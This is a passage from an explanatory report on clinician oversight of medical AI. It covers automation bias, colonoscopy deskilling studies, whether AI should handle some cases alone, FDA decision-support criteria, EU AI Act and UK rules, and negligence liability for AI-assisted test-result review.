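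A small eye-tracking experiment suggests that reviewers can perform worse with AI than without it. Ten NHS breast-screening readers each read 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This suggests that readers can fail to look where there is no prompt. The figures don't predict real miss rates, because the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see.

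Some errors are also impossible to see one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. In a study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors who reviewed the alerts could dismiss false alarms, but they would learn almost nothing about the two-thirds of sepsis cases that the model missed.

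Another objection is that clinicians often find it easier to approve an AI's output than to overrule it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking legal liability if the AI is right. The doctor may therefore order the biopsy without believing that the patient needs it.

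These are good reasons not to treat a signature as proof of safety, but they don't justify removing the clinician. The physicians in Biro's study corrected about a third of the faulty drafts, and those errors would have reached patients without review. Human advice can mislead too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

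Many of the critics want to improve review rather than reduce it. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, examines how much of the work of governing AI falls to individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles for now, with training and monitoring. In the long run, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems for use without constant oversight, partly because the places that most need medical AI may have few clinicians to oversee it.

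### Dividing the work

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research would separate the roles of AI and clinicians now, though cautiously. They wrote about radiology, but their proposal applies easily to test results. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three ways to do it:

- The AI goes first, for instance by gathering the relevant history from the EHR, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
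- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, such as clearly normal scans, while radiologists take others and the two share the rest.

Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes the scientists' main argument that merging the clinician's work with the AI's can lead people to ignore the AI or trust it too much. A clinician still interprets every scan in the first two arrangements, so the dispute is about the third.

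Evidence for letting AI work alone comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If the AI is better on its own than with a doctor, requiring a doctor's approval could make the result worse. Clinicians working unaided can also miss many cases, as at Stanford, where hospitalists had identified only 55% of the patients eligible for co-management. In a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes, one system worked without a specialist and detected eye disease with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

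Goh's result is weaker evidence about chart review than it seems. The score for GPT-4 alone came from a secondary analysis of six cases in which somebody had already written down every fact the model needed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) takes findings like this seriously but acknowledges that they do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In the eye trial, the image contained everything the AI had to judge.

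The harder problem is deciding which cases the AI should handle alone. Rajpurkar and Topol would allocate cases by complexity and clarity, and Mr Novak's looks both simple and clear. His result is only slightly abnormal and has an obvious explanation, and the guideline covers it. A system that handled the easy cases alone would probably handle his. Allocation works better where the chart or image contains nearly everything that matters, and where a silent trial has measured how many serious misses to expect. Chest X-rays from employee check-ups come closer to meeting these conditions than abnormal blood tests in general practice.

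Rajpurkar told RSNA that "we're not there yet" with AI that can competently handle the range of tasks a senior trainee does. He and Topol want pilot programmes that measure patient outcomes and publish the results.

### What a real review requires

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a paper that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene.

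Time is the easiest to check. If a GP has 60 results to review in an hour, she has one minute for each, and a ten-minute phone call to Mr Novak takes the time of ten results. A practice that sets this pace has largely decided that she will approve the drafts. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers, a professor at the university's business school, warns that assistive AI could place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

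The GP also needs to see the source records and know what information the AI lacked. For Mr Novak, the screen with the draft should also show his earlier ALT values, the date he started the statin and the blank alcohol field.

A clinician's power to overrule an AI tool depends on how much effort overruling takes. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, hospitalists could reject one of SCM Navigator's flags with a click and often did, so they evidently felt free to disagree. If every rejection had required a written justification, they might have accepted more patients who didn't need their care. When AI drafts a message, the power to overrule also requires that nothing is sent until the clinician has acted.

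### Do clinicians lose skills when they use AI?

Keeping a decision with a clinician helps only if the clinician can still make it without AI. The most widely discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where AI draws a box around possible polyps on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648 patients instead of 145.

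The study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have found growths less often. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may also have differed between the two periods, although the link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex.

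van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply published alongside their letter, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

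A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
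|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group had a statistically significant rise in detection rate with AI. Their apparent gain afterwards disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the doctors with the lowest detection rates did few in the final phase.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have kept their skills because they never relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian trial left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.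 It was also small, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

The work in both studies is very different from handling a GP's inbox. Colonoscopy is a visual search in real time, whereas a GP can reread a result or ask a colleague. There appear to be no comparable studies of clinicians who have used AI to summarise charts or sort results. The risk is plausible, because a GP who sees only what the AI flags gets less practice at spotting what it leaves out, but its size is unknown. It may be greatest for trainees, who could start using AI summaries before they have learned to review a long chart themselves.

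van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate measurements of how well clinicians perform with and without it. For a GP practice, this could mean that each doctor reads a batch of results unaided every few months, including some old ones whose outcome the practice already knows. The first batch should come before the AI does. Otherwise the practice will have nothing to compare the later scores with.

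## What do regulators require, and who is liable?

An American hospital can often introduce a chart summary tool that no regulator has assessed, but software that declares X-rays normal falls under the rules for medical devices. Whether those rules apply depends on what the software analyses and whether a clinician can check the basis of its advice. European and British rules differ on which software counts as a medical device, and device rules don't determine who is liable if a patient is harmed.

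### When US law counts software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how it interprets this exclusion. Software has to meet all four criteria in the statute:

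1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a radiologist's written report or a potassium result in the EHR.
3. It gives recommendations to a clinician and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them.

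The FDA's guidance isn't binding. According to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it clears up some confusion but is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

In FDA's view, software that gives a specific directive rather than options fails the third criterion. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, software reads the history of a patient with chronic back pain and recommends either continued treatment without surgery or referral to a surgeon. This policy might also cover the polyp follow-up tool that Zecevic and colleagues built.

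### Three tools under the four criteria

The entries in this table are interpretations of the guidance, not FDA decisions:

| Criterion | LLM that summarises a chart | LLM that ranks laboratory results | Software that clears X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, if it reads only text and results | Usually met | Not met |
| Works with medical information | Met | Usually met | Not met |
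| Supports the clinician's judgement | Met, if it informs and doesn't direct | Doubtful if it raises an alarm | Not met |
| Clinician can review the basis | Depends on what the screen shows | Not met for urgent decisions | Not met |
| Likely status | Often not a device | Depends on its purpose | Device |

**Chart summaries.** FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can stay outside the device rules. Whether a summary does so depends more on the source of its information than on its format. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for an LLM that summarises a radiologist's findings, even if it also proposes a diagnosis for a clinician to review and finalise. If the same software also measures something on the scan, FDA intends to regulate it as a device.

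None of FDA's examples mentions LLMs, so it is unclear how the agency would treat a summary that invents an appointment or leaves out a nurse's note. FDA does recommend telling the clinician which information the software used and what was missing. A summary based on the last 12 months of notes would fit that advice better if it showed the date range and linked each statement to its source.

**Ranking laboratory results.** In FDA's examples, software that flags a low potassium level when a clinician prescribes the heart drug digoxin can stay outside the device rules, provided the laboratory or a clinician has set the reference range. Software that combines heart tracing reports with blood results to identify a possible heart attack is a device. FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice.

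An LLM that moved Mr Bell to the top of the inbox because he might be bleeding would be close to the heart attack example. The more a company promises to detect emergencies, the stronger the case for treating its software as a device. A company that promises only a better-organised inbox could argue for lighter rules, even if its software ranks the same results. The FDA gives no example of software that ranks several patients' results against one another, and the prioritised lists it describes contain options for one patient.

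Analysing trends can also affect whether software counts as a device. FDA treats repeated measurements of a heart damage marker over 24 hours as a pattern, so software that uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack is a device. But it lists software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry among the functions that can fall outside the device definition. Two haemoglobin results six weeks apart look more like the daily tests, though FDA acknowledges a continuum.

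Software that clears X-rays is a medical device because it analyses an image. Software that only reorders the radiologist's reading list is also a device if it does so by analysing the images, even though a radiologist still reads every X-ray.

Software that closes normal blood results unread seems unlikely to qualify for the exclusion either, even though it doesn't analyse images, because no clinician receives a recommendation and can review its basis. FDA also treats software that makes recommendations directly to patients as a device. This could include software that automatically texts patients advice about treatment, but not software that drafts a comment for a clinician to edit before sending.

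### Why the clinician's ability to review matters

If software meets the other three criteria, the device rules apply only if the clinician can't review the basis for its advice. FDA recommends explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. FDA also says the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing.

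A large training set does not make up for missing explanations. In another of FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram report, and the clinician has enough time to consider its advice. FDA still counts the software as a device because the clinician can't tell which facts from the chart it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or what most influenced its suggestions.

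The criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the clinician is able to review. It doesn't require proof that clinicians actually review the advice. FDA discusses automation bias and says some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it sets no limit on how many errors clinicians may miss. A tool can therefore stay outside the device rules even if its users, like the physicians in Biro's study, miss most of its mistakes.

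Hospitals may also get less information from suppliers when they choose a tool. As of January 2026, developers of federally certified EHR software had to publish details about the predictive tools they supplied with it, including AI, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the government's health technology office (ONC) proposed removing these "model card" requirements to reduce developers' costs. The proposal wouldn't change which tools count as medical devices.

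### Results that reach the patient first

An American hospital generally can't make patients wait for a result until a clinician has read it. Federal rules prohibit "information blocking", which means interfering with access to electronic health information when no exception applies. ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021) says that a policy of delaying laboratory results for any length of time so that a clinician can review them first would probably count as interference. It also says that such a policy does not qualify for the exception for preventing harm. Whether the policy broke the rules would depend on the circumstances and the hospital's intent.

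Hospitals don't have to release results that nobody has asked for. Once a patient requests access, though, the hospital has to respond promptly, so the patient may see a result at the same time as the clinician (ONC, *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results*, 2021). Patients can also choose to wait, for example for three days or until the clinician has reviewed the result (ONC, *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release*, 2022).

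Some states require a delay before certain test results are released electronically. The Texas Legislature has barred hospitals and clinics from releasing some results this way before the third day after they become final. The law covers pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that may reveal a genetic marker. Its effective date is 1 September 2025, according to the Sequoia Project's *Relating to the disclosure of certain medical information by electronic means*. Reed Smith's *Texas Senate Bill No. 922* explains that complying with the law isn't information blocking, because the federal definition exempts practices required by law. Texas Standard reports that Kentucky and California have similar laws, although California's sets no maximum delay and covers other conditions.

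Most patients seem to prefer seeing results quickly. In a survey that ONC describes, 95.3% of patients with abnormal results wanted to keep getting them immediately, even though they were nearly twice as likely to report worry as patients with normal results. Respondents already had access to results this way, so patients who avoid online records may feel differently.

Under these rules, a hospital can't hold back every result until an LLM has ranked it or drafted a comment. If the LLM puts an important result at the bottom of the inbox, the patient may read it before the clinician does and phone the clinic, but only if they realise it matters. In Texas, a good ranking could bring suspected cancers to a clinician's attention within the three days, before the patient reads about them alone.

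### Device law and human oversight in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software with a medical purpose is generally a device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. EU law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for advice that a clinician can review, so an LLM summary that its maker intends for treatment decisions could need such an assessment in the EU but not in the United States.

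The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act limits this rule to devices that need an outside assessment.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals that use the systems also have duties, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the Act's competence and training requirements for users of high-risk systems remain in place.

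Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every output, though it does require two people to confirm a match when an AI system identifies somebody from biometric data. So software that clears mammograms without a radiologist could arguably comply if staff can monitor it, understand where it fails and switch it off. This interpretation is untested because the deadline for complying hasn't arrived.

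The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. One of these is the triage of emergency patients, which is different from sorting test results in a GP's inbox.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier deadline was 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

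Many products will have longer than that. A system already in use before its compliance date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a product such as ChestLink could stay outside them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, and that deadline may apply to some public hospitals.

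The oversight duty could also change before it applies to medical devices. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

### What UK regulators expect

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects GP practices in England. It expects practices to show that their system for managing test results works, but doesn't tell them which system to use. Its guidance allows non-clinical staff to review normal results "with appropriate safeguards". Anyone who reviews results should have access to the patient's record, training to understand what the results mean, and supervision. Clinicians remain responsible for acting on results that change a patient's care. Practices should audit the system regularly.

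CQC last updated this guidance in November 2023, and it doesn't mention AI. A trained receptionist who notices "please refer" in a normal-looking report can ask a doctor, but filing software will file the report unless somebody has written a rule for those words. A practice could argue that the software does the same job as the receptionist, but this difference weakens the argument. For software, the nearest equivalents to training and supervision are testing before use and regular audits of filed results. CQC also says practices should contact patients whose results need action and not just rely on them to call.

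The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software, in the UK. According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, using generative AI to summarise would probably make a product a medical device. The same reasoning may apply to chart summaries. NHS clinical safety standards require both the supplier and the organisation using the software to identify hazards and plan how to control them. X-ray reports still need human sign-off.

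### Who answers for a mistake?

Complying with these rules doesn't protect a clinician or hospital from a negligence claim. In England, the patient has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused harm. Several decided cases explain how courts apply these tests:

- In *Bolam* (1957), the court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way.
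- In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion of those doctors has to stand up to logical analysis.
- In *Barnett*, from the 1960s, a hospital sent away a man with arsenic poisoning without examining him. This was negligent, but his widow lost because he would have died anyway.
- In *Darnley* (2018), a hospital receptionist wrongly told a man with a head injury that he would have to wait up to four or five hours. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court found the hospital trust negligent, even though the receptionist was not a clinician.

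None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to AI is argument and not settled law.

**The clinician accepts a wrong output.** The clinician is the most obvious person to hold liable, because they made the final decision. A defence lawyer might cite Biro's study to argue that most doctors would have missed the same error. Under *Bolitho*, a court could still find it indefensible to send advice without reading the patient's message, however common that is. CQC similarly holds the prescriber who signs a prescription accountable, even if other staff prepared it.

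The employer may share the blame if it made careful review impossible, for example by giving a GP 60 results an hour. The patient may also have a claim against the supplier. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so patients will have to prove only that the software was defective and caused the harm, not that its maker was careless. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

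In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device can affect claims against its maker. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that FDA's most demanding form of approval can block many claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that reached the market through a less demanding route. Makers of software outside the device rules cannot use FDA approval to block these claims.

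A clinician who overrules a correct AI output has a good defence under *Bolam* if they followed accepted practice. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen made a similar argument about American law in 2019, and thought the law would encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do. This is commentary, and the accepted standard may shift as AI becomes routine. The EHR may record that the clinician saw a warning and dismissed it, so a short note of the reason could matter later.

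If the software closes a result that no clinician saw, there is no clinician's decision to examine, so attention would probably turn to whoever chose the software, set its thresholds and checked its performance. In *Darnley*, the closest comparison, the hospital was responsible for misleading information from someone who wasn't a clinician. If a practice's software wrongly texts a patient "normal, no action needed", the practice could find it hard to blame the software. A silent trial and regular audits would help the practice show that relying on the software was reasonable.

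The patient would still have to prove that a clinician who read the result would have acted on it, and that this would have prevented the harm. A finding of neglect at an inquest, as in Stephen Rhodes's case, wouldn't be enough, because a coroner can't decide civil liability.
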